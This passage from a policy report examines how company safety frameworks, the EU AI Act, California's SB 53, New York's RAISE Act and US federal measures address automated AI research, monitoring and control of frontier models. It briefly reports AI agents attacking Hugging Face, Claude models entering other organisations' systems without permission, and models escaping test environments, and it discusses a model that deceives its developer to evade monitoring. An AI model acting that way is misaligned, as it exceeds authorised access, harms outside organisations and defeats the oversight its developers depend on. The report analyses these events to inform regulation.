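The panel gave Anthropic the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B−. OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C− and xAI a D. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling highly advanced AI. The panel wanted measurable thresholds. It also wanted Google DeepMind to have an executive risk officer and an independent audit, because it was unclear who could halt a deployment without top management's agreement.

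### Chinese developers and the missing frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's index covers three Chinese developers and gives Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D− overall and DeepSeek an F. The institute attributed all three ratings largely to China's regulatory environment rather than to the companies' own choices. A company without a framework can therefore still face rules. But the panel thought that leaving the handling of highly advanced AI entirely to the government amounted to "complete passivity".

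Z.ai was the only one of the three to answer the institute's survey, and it received some credit for addressing threats from internal deployment. It had also signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu.ai, which committed it to publishing a framework by early 2025. It missed that deadline, and at least eight of the twenty signatories, including France's Mistral, had still not published one by December 2025. Mistral came last in the index, behind all three Chinese companies.

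In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about them. These are general good practices, and an outsider can't use them to tell when a company should respond to faster research.

### What one company's threshold can achieve

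A framework applies only to the company that wrote it. Suppose a leading developer crosses a threshold and takes six months to build the security its framework requires. If a rival four months behind has no such threshold, it will have had a comparable model with weaker protection for two months by the time the leader finishes. If the rival releases its weights for anyone to download, attackers no longer have much reason to steal the leader's. Nobody can recall an open model or monitor how every user runs it.

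Google DeepMind writes that some of its safeguards would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. It may also settle for the security that others apply, so a careless rival could lower the standard at a careful company.

A small group that downloaded an open model's weights could not reproduce a frontier laboratory, but a government or a large company with plenty of chips might get much closer.

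A rival's carelessness may justify weaker protection against misuse, but not weaker control of a company's own research agents. Google DeepMind's rules partly reflect this difference. They list the existence of equally capable, less protected public models among the factors the company may consider when assessing misuse, but not in the corresponding list for AI research automation. OpenAI's clause on relaxing safeguards does not distinguish between misuse and research automation.

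Supporters of voluntary frameworks can reply that leading developers set a norm for others when they disclose their practices. The record partly supports this, since eleven other developers followed Anthropic's example in a little over two years. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the index after publishing a more detailed framework. Legislators in California and the European Union have since made parts of the practice a legal duty.

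Google's disclosures have also improved. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the summary of a model's abilities and limits that companies usually publish alongside it. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had been calling the card "forthcoming" for a week, despite its earlier promises of transparency. By contrast, Google's report on Argon runs to more than ninety pages.

Length is a poor measure of disclosure, though. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, a commentary on such documents, argues that readers should be able to follow the reasoning from a measured behaviour to a claim about safety, and then to the safeguards and the remaining risk. Otherwise they get only a summary of the company's judgement. For acceleration, a company would have to publish how it measured its pace and what it used for comparison.

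The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases citing what competitors might do. Companies copied one another when they wrote their frameworks, and they may do the same when loosening them. Disclosure makes such a retreat visible, but only at companies that have published commitments.

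## The European Union's AI Act and its Code of Practice

A company can rewrite its own safety framework, but it must also obey the AI Act if it sells advanced models in the European Union. The Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires developers to assess and reduce the most serious risks from their models. Its Code of Practice lists automated AI research as a source of those risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach their duties. However, most of the duties apply only when a company places a model on the European market, and the provisions on automated research do not address how fast the research is going.

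### Which models count

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under *Article 51*, a model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, using criteria that include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

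The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. *Recital 112*, an explanatory note to the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that companies allocate computing power well in advance. A developer may therefore have to notify the Commission before training ends, much earlier than a product launch.

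A fixed amount of computing becomes a worse guide to a model's capability as algorithms improve. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient in a year, as in the earlier example, then a year later a developer can match a model trained with 10^25 operations using only about 3.3 × 10^24. If they become 27 times as efficient, the developer needs only about 3.7 × 10^23. The leading developers use far more than the threshold and would remain covered, but a company behind them could build a very capable model without reaching it.

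The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had the opposite worry. In a July 2025 statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years, although they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies. The Commission can change the threshold to reflect better algorithms or chips, which would help with both problems, but the text in force in late July 2026 still had the original number.

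### From the Act to the Code

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces the four main duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must test the model with up-to-date methods, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The second duty covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, so it includes dangers that arise before release.

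The details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies with the Act by other adequate means. The Code's Safety and Security chapter turns the frontier safety frameworks that companies had invented for themselves into something a regulator can inspect.

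Each signatory must write a framework that divides systemic risks into tiers, specifies the safeguards each tier needs, and explains what level of risk is acceptable. The signatory must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the framework. CSET, the Georgetown centre that held the 2025 workshop on automated research, lists four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

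Signatories also agree to develop, release or use a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. As written, this goes further than Anthropic's current policy, in which the company no longer promises to keep risk acceptable regardless of what competitors do. But each signatory sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether its model meets them. The AI Office can challenge a poor justification, though the Code sets no numerical limit for it to enforce.

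Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report with its assessment and safeguards, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a summary by a Dutch organisation. After a serious incident, the developer must file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with the shortest deadline for disruption of critical infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute notes that the developer must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines are short enough to be useful even if research is moving twice as fast. But a doubling in the pace of research probably wouldn't count as an incident, because the reports have to describe the harm and who suffered it, and the doubling causes no immediate harm.

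### What the texts say about automated research

In the Act itself, Recital 110 briefly lists "unintended issues of control" among the risks that need attention, along with models copying themselves or "training other models". Recitals explain a law's purpose and help courts interpret it, but they do not create duties by themselves.

The Code addresses automated AI research more directly. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary, quotes an appendix to the Code that names "capabilities to automate AI research and development" as a source of systemic risk. Signatories must take such sources into account when they identify risks. In their Model Reports, they must describe how a model has been used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and outline how they intend to develop it further over the next six months, including with the help of other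 AI systems.

None of these provisions requires a developer to measure its rate of progress. A company could truthfully report that its agents write most of its code and run many of its experiments, and still not have calculated whether its models are improving 20% faster or twice as fast.

The Code comes closest to requiring a forecast of acceleration in its rules for frameworks. For each risk it has divided into tiers, a company must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and explain its assumptions. If a company made a twofold acceleration one of its tiers, it would have to tell the AI Office when it expected to reach that tier. The Code also mentions forecasts of algorithmic efficiency and computing use as one way to gather background information, but companies can choose other methods.

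Signatories must reassess their frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks no longer work. One reason the Code gives is that "how the Signatories develop models will change materially" in a way likely to make the risk unacceptable. Automating much of the research would be such a change.

Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they choose themselves. The Code suggests that these points could depend on time, training, or the computing power used to run a model. A company that chose the last of these might catch a sharp rise in research that OpenAI's framework could miss, if the rise came from running many more copies of a model that had already passed its tests.

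### A model that never leaves the company

The AI Act may not cover a very capable model that its developer does not sell but uses to build a successor. For general-purpose models, the Act applies to developers, including foreign ones, that place them on the EU market, which means first supplying them for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market.

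*Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reads these words literally and concludes that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. On that reading, the Act does not cover the internal model, however capable it is.

Pistillo argues for a broader reading, while accepting that the question is open. The argument runs as follows:

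1. The Act also applies to companies that "put into service" an AI system, and this includes supplying a system for their own use in the Union. Nobody has to buy it.
2. To do research by itself, a model needs tools, computing power and access to code. Once a company has added these, the model is part of an AI system.
3. Under recital 97, a model that a developer builds into its own system counts as placed on the market when the system goes into service.
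4. The duties for models therefore apply, even though the company has released nothing.

The same recital exempts some models used for purely internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 97*. The European Commission's Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), also says that the internal-use exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

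A company might instead claim the Act's exemption for systems built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow, because the Act treats research aimed at products differently. To roughly distinguish the two, Pistillo borrows from the EU's chemicals law, under which scientific research happens at laboratory scale in controlled conditions, while product research includes improving a production process. A small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would probably qualify for the exemption, but thousands of agents building the next commercial model would not. The comparison is imperfect because some pure science, such as the work at the Large Hadron Collider, is done at enormous scale.

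The broader reading is persuasive for a company whose European staff use the model. It is much weaker if all the users are in San Francisco, because the first step requires use "in the Union". Pistillo points to a separate clause on foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU, which might apply if the company sent research results to a European office. But the systemic-risk duties apply to models, and that clause, which covers systems, does not clearly place the underlying model on the market.

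| How the company uses the model | Do the duties for models with systemic risk apply? |
|---|---|
| Only staff outside the EU use it, and its output stays there | Probably not |
| Staff abroad use it and send the research results to an EU office | Unclear, since the Act may cover the system but not the model |
| Staff in an EU office use it as part of an internal AI system | Arguably yes |
| The company later releases the same model in the EU | Yes, and the Code's duties include risks during development |
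| The company releases only the successor in the EU | Yes for the successor, but not clearly for the model that built it |

The phrase "placed on the market" leaves a gap. Duties can begin during training for a model intended for European customers, but they may never begin for a model that doesn't reach those customers. The most worrying use of a model fits this gap quite closely.

This matters more the longer companies keep models to themselves. Pistillo cites a METR estimate that internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. If the pace of progress doubled, a two-month lead would equal four months of progress at the old pace, which is uncomfortable but limited. The gap would be wider if companies held back their best models for longer, as Google did with Gemini 4 Argon and as Anthropic began to do in November. Both had safety reasons for restricting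 access, but under both the Code and Google DeepMind's framework, delaying a release can also delay the full risk assessment.

The Commission could narrow the gap by stating plainly that it regards internal research on a frontier model as covered by the Act. According to Pistillo, the Commission's guidelines already give use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. But the guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, as the Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ*. A company could therefore contest the point for years.

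### The powers that began in August 2026

The systemic-risk duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. For the first year the Commission could not enforce them. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the three powers it gained on 2 August 2026:

- It can demand documents and other information from a developer.
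- It can evaluate a model directly or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to source code if needed.
- It can require a developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and in the most serious cases to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication. Christoph calculates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. A fine that large would concern a chief executive, but a company can be fined only after it is found to have broken the rules, so the threat depends on which models the rules cover.

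A developer whose model was withdrawn from the European market could still use it in California to build the next one. Withdrawal would lose the company customers, so the threat of it might still influence what the company does internally. The Commission could also order stronger safeguards for any model within the Act's scope, but it has no clear power to halt research on a model that has never been on the European market.

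The Commission's power to demand information looks the most valuable for dealing with accelerated AI development. Anthropic sells models in Europe and has signed the Code, which names automated research as a source of systemic risk. The Commission could therefore make a good case for seeing METR's unredacted assessment, to check whether Anthropic has judged those models' risks properly. The Act also requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, which weakens Anthropic's reason for the redactions.

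In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases in which talking is not enough. It writes that in one important way "nothing changes in August", because it had already been receiving information and holding such discussions for a year. The document names no formal case against a developer.

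Beginning this way makes sense because the developers know more than the regulator, and a company that expects a fine may share less. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's law on large online platforms, under which the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months but fined nobody in the first year. Platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. A similar year without fines would be riskier if the AI under investigation were improving at twice its old speed.

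### Who signed, and what it costs them

The Code's signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta is the most prominent developer to have refused to sign, but it is still subject to the Act. The Commission has said that companies outside the Code can expect more requests for information and will have to explain themselves in more detail. The Code is mainly about reporting to a regulator, so Mistral may have given the AI Office a framework that the public has not seen.

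Companies have complained about the burden of the Act as a whole, and European legislators partly agreed. In July 2026 they amended it through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to its preamble, compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards were late and national governments had been slow to set up the bodies to apply the law. In May, Christoph described the draft as delaying rules for "high-risk" uses of AI to as late as December 2027 but leaving the powers over general-purpose models unchanged. The compute threshold and the two-week notification rule are also unchanged.

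The case for relief is weaker for frontier developers than for a small firm trying to work out whether its product is high-risk. The Code's drafters expected only a handful of developers to face the systemic-risk duties, and most of those that signed already had frameworks of their own. Signatories can reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate, and the Code allows simpler procedures for smaller companies. But every significant new model needs a new review. If models come out twice as often, the paperwork roughly doubles, and some of the people who write it would otherwise be improving the safeguards.

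The AI Office has to read all of this, and it may struggle more than the companies do. In their 2025 statement, the Code's chairs endorsed a call to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people, with 200 working on the Act overall. The unit's current staffing and budget are unclear. Christoph calls it small and reports that Pour Demain, a policy organisation, found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. AI could advance a great deal before then at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic.

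The office can hire outside evaluators, but Christoph notes that very few people are qualified to assess frontier models. The chairs thought the Commission would also have to pay technical staff much more than usual and recruit them faster, because the same people can work for the companies or for Britain's AI Security Institute. They praised its current staff but said urgent deadlines took up so much of the staff's time that "it is nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They asked for a unit to do that and an anonymous channel for company employees to report concerns. Employees may be the only people who know that an unreleased model has started to speed up research.

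More staff would help with the Act in general, but measuring the acceleration of research takes few people, as METR's work at Anthropic showed. A small unit with the right expertise could do it at the main developers if that were part of its job.

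## The California and New York laws

California's law avoids the main gap in the European one. It applies as soon as a company starts training a large enough model, even if nobody outside the company uses the model. The biggest developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But the law doesn't let any official order a company to stop training or using a model, and a company can comply without telling anyone how fast its research is going. New York has copied most of the law, and from 1 January 2027 its regulators will be able to ask for more.

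### Which developers California covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the European threshold. The total includes operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can't stay under the threshold by splitting training into stages.

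Most of the important duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting their affiliates. Revenue is a poor test because a well-funded start-up that used its models only to build better models might sell almost nothing. It would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to write a safety framework or send summaries of its internal risks. SB 53 also sets fines only for large developers, so the start-up would face no fine under that law for hiding an incident.

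### Making companies follow their own frameworks

A large developer must write, publish, "implement" and "comply with" a frontier safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment, security for unreleased model weights and risks from internal use. It must also explain how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to use a model "extensively internally". AI research automation is not among the ten subjects, and the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could set a threshold at a twofold or fivefold acceleration, or leave acceleration out.

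The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, whereas the European maximum is at least 3%. Still, the developer is legally bound by each promise in its framework for as long as the promise stays there.

Under California's SB 53, a company can remove a promise from its safety framework. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. SB 53 was in force in February 2026, when Anthropic ended its promise to keep risk acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and the law does not forbid such a change. Companies can also choose which document to put their promises in. OpenAI's rule about halting development at the Critical level is in its Preparedness Framework, not in the companion document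 it wrote for Californian and European law, and it is unclear whether California could enforce that rule.

### What the state would learn about faster research

Suppose a large developer has doubled its rate of progress by using AI agents that run on a model it has no plans to release. California law would not require it to publish a transparency report, because that duty begins when a company makes a model available to others. The developer would still have to send summaries of its internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. These summaries are due every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that the company chooses. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

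The summaries cover assessments of catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
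- carry out a cyberattack, or something like murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Acceleration is not on the list, though it can make each item on it more likely. A careful company might report its pace as a reason to worry about losing control of its agents, while another could conclude that its safeguards are adequate and leave the pace out. SB 53 did not clearly require Anthropic to tell California its private estimate of its acceleration in August, which was just under 2.

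Each quarterly report also covers more progress when research is faster. With the 9-fold yearly scaleup used earlier, models improve by a factor of about 1.7 between reports. At double the pace the factor is 3, and at OpenAI's fivefold pace it is about 16.

SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. This could stop a company from flatly denying an acceleration that its framework requires it to act on. It probably would not cover Anthropic's public wording in August, because the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

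Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, as long as they describe the redactions and keep the originals for five years. SB 53 does not give the emergency office the power to demand those originals, question staff or test a model, so the office mostly has to rely on what companies send.

### An attack that did not count as an incident

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

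According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said that the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold. That fits the law's definition, under which stolen or altered model weights and loss of control of a model count only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but only on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion.

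The remaining category is the most useful for automated research. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A research agent that hid its work from monitors might qualify even if it hurt no one. However, the company is the first to judge how much the risk has risen, and it has an obvious interest in finding the increase small.

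### Which employees can speak up

SB 53 prohibits retaliation against "covered" employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern.

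California's whistleblower protections for AI employees cover only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An engineer who builds research agents and sees the pace of AI development double is probably not covered. Older California law still protects that engineer for reporting violations of the law, but accelerating AI development is not a violation.

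### What New York adds

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a tougher law. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its fines went up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only with changes that brought it much closer to SB 53. She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

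The amended act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definitions of a frontier model, catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident as California's law, so the attack on Hugging Face probably would not have counted in New York either. The two laws differ mainly in deadlines and in the powers of the office that receives the reports.

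| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has reason to believe, that one has occurred |
| Summaries of internal risk | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Every three months, or on another schedule the office agrees to |
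| Sharing those summaries with other agencies | Not mentioned, unlike sharing incident reports | Allowed |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for covered employees | None in the act |
| Maximum fine for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Adding new reporting duties | Needs a new law | The office can do it by regulation |
| Ordering a halt to training or internal use on safety grounds | No | No |

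The office's power to add reporting duties is its most valuable one for dealing with accelerated research. It may consider new requirements if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. It could ask every large developer for dated index scores for its strongest models, including unreleased ones, which would provide the kind of evidence METR used at Anthropic. The office could make such a rule without a new state law, though a company might challenge the rule in court.

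New York's weakness is that its act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. A research model used only by staff in San Francisco may be outside the act until the company releases it. California's law has no such limit, and several of the leading developers are based there, but the state's emergency office can't write the rule that New York could.

Large developers must also register before they develop or operate a frontier model in New York. They have to name their main owners and a contact person, and renew at least every two years. The fine for not registering is $1,000 a day. The state learns who is building frontier models, but a developer does not have to show that its models are safe in order to register.

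### The people who read the reports

New York is still building its oversight team. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the new office, DIGIT, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who used to run compliance at an AI security company. DIGIT opened registration on 10 November. A week later, the state attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws. The unit, led by Cristy Phillips, was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

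DIGIT should have less trouble with funding than many regulators, because large developers have to pay its operating costs. It will have more trouble finding people who can judge whether a company's account of its own acceleration is plausible. Lawyers can check whether a summary arrived on time, but they would struggle to spot that a company had chosen a convenient baseline.

It is unclear how many people read the reports in California. At least one AI policy researcher, Michael Chen, has joined the emergency office after working on Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to put SB 53 into practice. The public will see little of what the office receives. From January 2027 it must publish a yearly report with combined, anonymised details of incidents, but SB 53 does not require it to publish anything about the internal-use summaries. New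 York's yearly reports start in 2028 and can include any information the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, so they could include a general account of how fast research is moving.

### Washington's attempts to override the states

PYMNTS (2025) reported that in June 2025 Congress was considering a 10-year ban on state regulation of AI developers as part of a large budget bill. The Senate removed the ban the following month. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws that conflict with his policy of light regulation. The order also threatened states' broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the task force would have to persuade a court.

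A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would, for three years, override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Nobody had formally introduced it by early December. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so passing the draft could end the reports on internal use unless Congress replaced them.

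Supporters of an override say that a few states should not make policy for the country. Thierer told Congress that more than 1,000 AI-related bills were pending and that a costly patchwork of laws would hurt America in its competition with China (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*). A White House official made much the same argument to Spangler. But Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

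The argument against a patchwork of state laws is reasonable for AI law in general but weak for these two laws. *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require as identical. Both states can also let developers meet an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents instead of the state's own. A single national law would be simpler and could assign oversight to an agency with more expertise. But a federal override that didn't replace the state laws would save companies a modest amount of paperwork and leave the states with less information just as AI research speeds up.

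### A first step, or voluntary policies on paper?

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly favor letting companies design the safeguards, since companies know most about their own models, while the state requires them to disclose their evidence and uses it to write better laws later. They call SB 53 "a critical first step" but think California still has to deal with recursive self-improvement. One writer of their study has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, both of which the study discusses.

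Others argue that California's law mostly codifies what companies were already doing. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* agrees that the major companies already claim to follow much of what it requires, but sees a benefit in making their rivals do the same. That benefit is real because several developers had published weak frameworks or none.

Critics have a stronger argument about verification. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The final law only requires companies to describe how they use outside assessors. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also objects that the law includes no emergency powers, so it would not authorise an official to act on a report showing that a catastrophe was imminent.

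A disclosure law can be a sound first step if it produces the evidence that legislators need for the next one. SB 53 mostly doesn't do this for accelerated research, because it does not require companies to report the rate of progress. An attack that companies did not have to report under the law changed minds in 2026. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed the law, made this request in August. On 7 December, less than a year after the law took effect, California legislators introduced a bill that would let the emergency office suspend a model's training, internal use or release.

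## The United States federal government

The United States has no federal counterpart to the California and New York laws. Federal officials test frontier models only when companies agree, and the White House responded to a run of AI security incidents in 2026 with a voluntary accord. The government has strong powers under other laws, such as those on consumer protection and defence procurement. It could use these powers to force a company to hand over evidence about faster research, but they offer no clear way to slow that research.

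### A small testing centre with its third name

The government's main testing body began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. SSTI, a nonprofit that follows technology policy, reported that the centre would become industry's main contact in government and would focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. By mid-October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

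The centre relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It signed the first ones with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit its new mission. In May 2026 NIST announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, under which the centre tests models before release. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to ExecutiveGov, a government contracting news site. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can find out what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. The centre can also test in classified settings, with experts from other agencies.

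Classified testing would help the centre study accelerated research, because the centre could read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment without exposing it to rivals. The centre does not appear to have announced any work on AI research automation since its change of mission, although its joint tests with its British counterpart in late 2024 included software and AI development. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* mentions seventeen tasks under the president's AI Action Plan, in areas such as measurement science, national security evaluations and global competition. Estimating a company's rate of progress would fit easily into measurement science if the company agreed to supply the data.

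The centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. That would pay for 40 employees at $250,000 each a year if the centre spent money on nothing else. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents each use more than $7,000 of computing a day at customer prices, so the centre's budget would cover the computing of fewer than six of them for a working year.

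To measure acceleration, the centre would need staff with the right expertise and access to the companies' internal data. Money is probably not the obstacle, since METR's work at Anthropic took only a few people.

The centre also needs stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) found no public explanation. The head of NIST now doubles as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Some work has continued. In October, the data company Scale AI published a benchmark for chemistry risks through a partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

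Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear that politics could alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right. An estimate of AI acceleration that reached the president quickly would be valuable even if the public never saw it, but outsiders could not tell whether anyone had softened it on the way.

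An executive order of June 2026 lets companies give security agencies early access to their most capable models for cyber operations, but the government cannot approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but it still had not released the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A review tied to a launch would probably miss a model that a company used only for its own research.

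### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Three of the companies had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached outside their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission.

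The accord is only a page or two long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
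2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that problems get fixed.

Mascellino's summary of the accord includes no provision on automating AI research, the rate of progress or using models to build their successors. The accord's controls start with training, so they should cover a model that is never sold. A company could also interpret "capabilities" to include the ability to do AI research. But a company that monitored only hacking and weapons capabilities could double its pace of development, pass its audit and have nothing to report to its board about the acceleration.

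The accord creates no regulatory requirements, and a company that ignores it faces no stated penalty. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as the formal adoption of self-regulation, though the accord's text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, one of Trump's AI advisers, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

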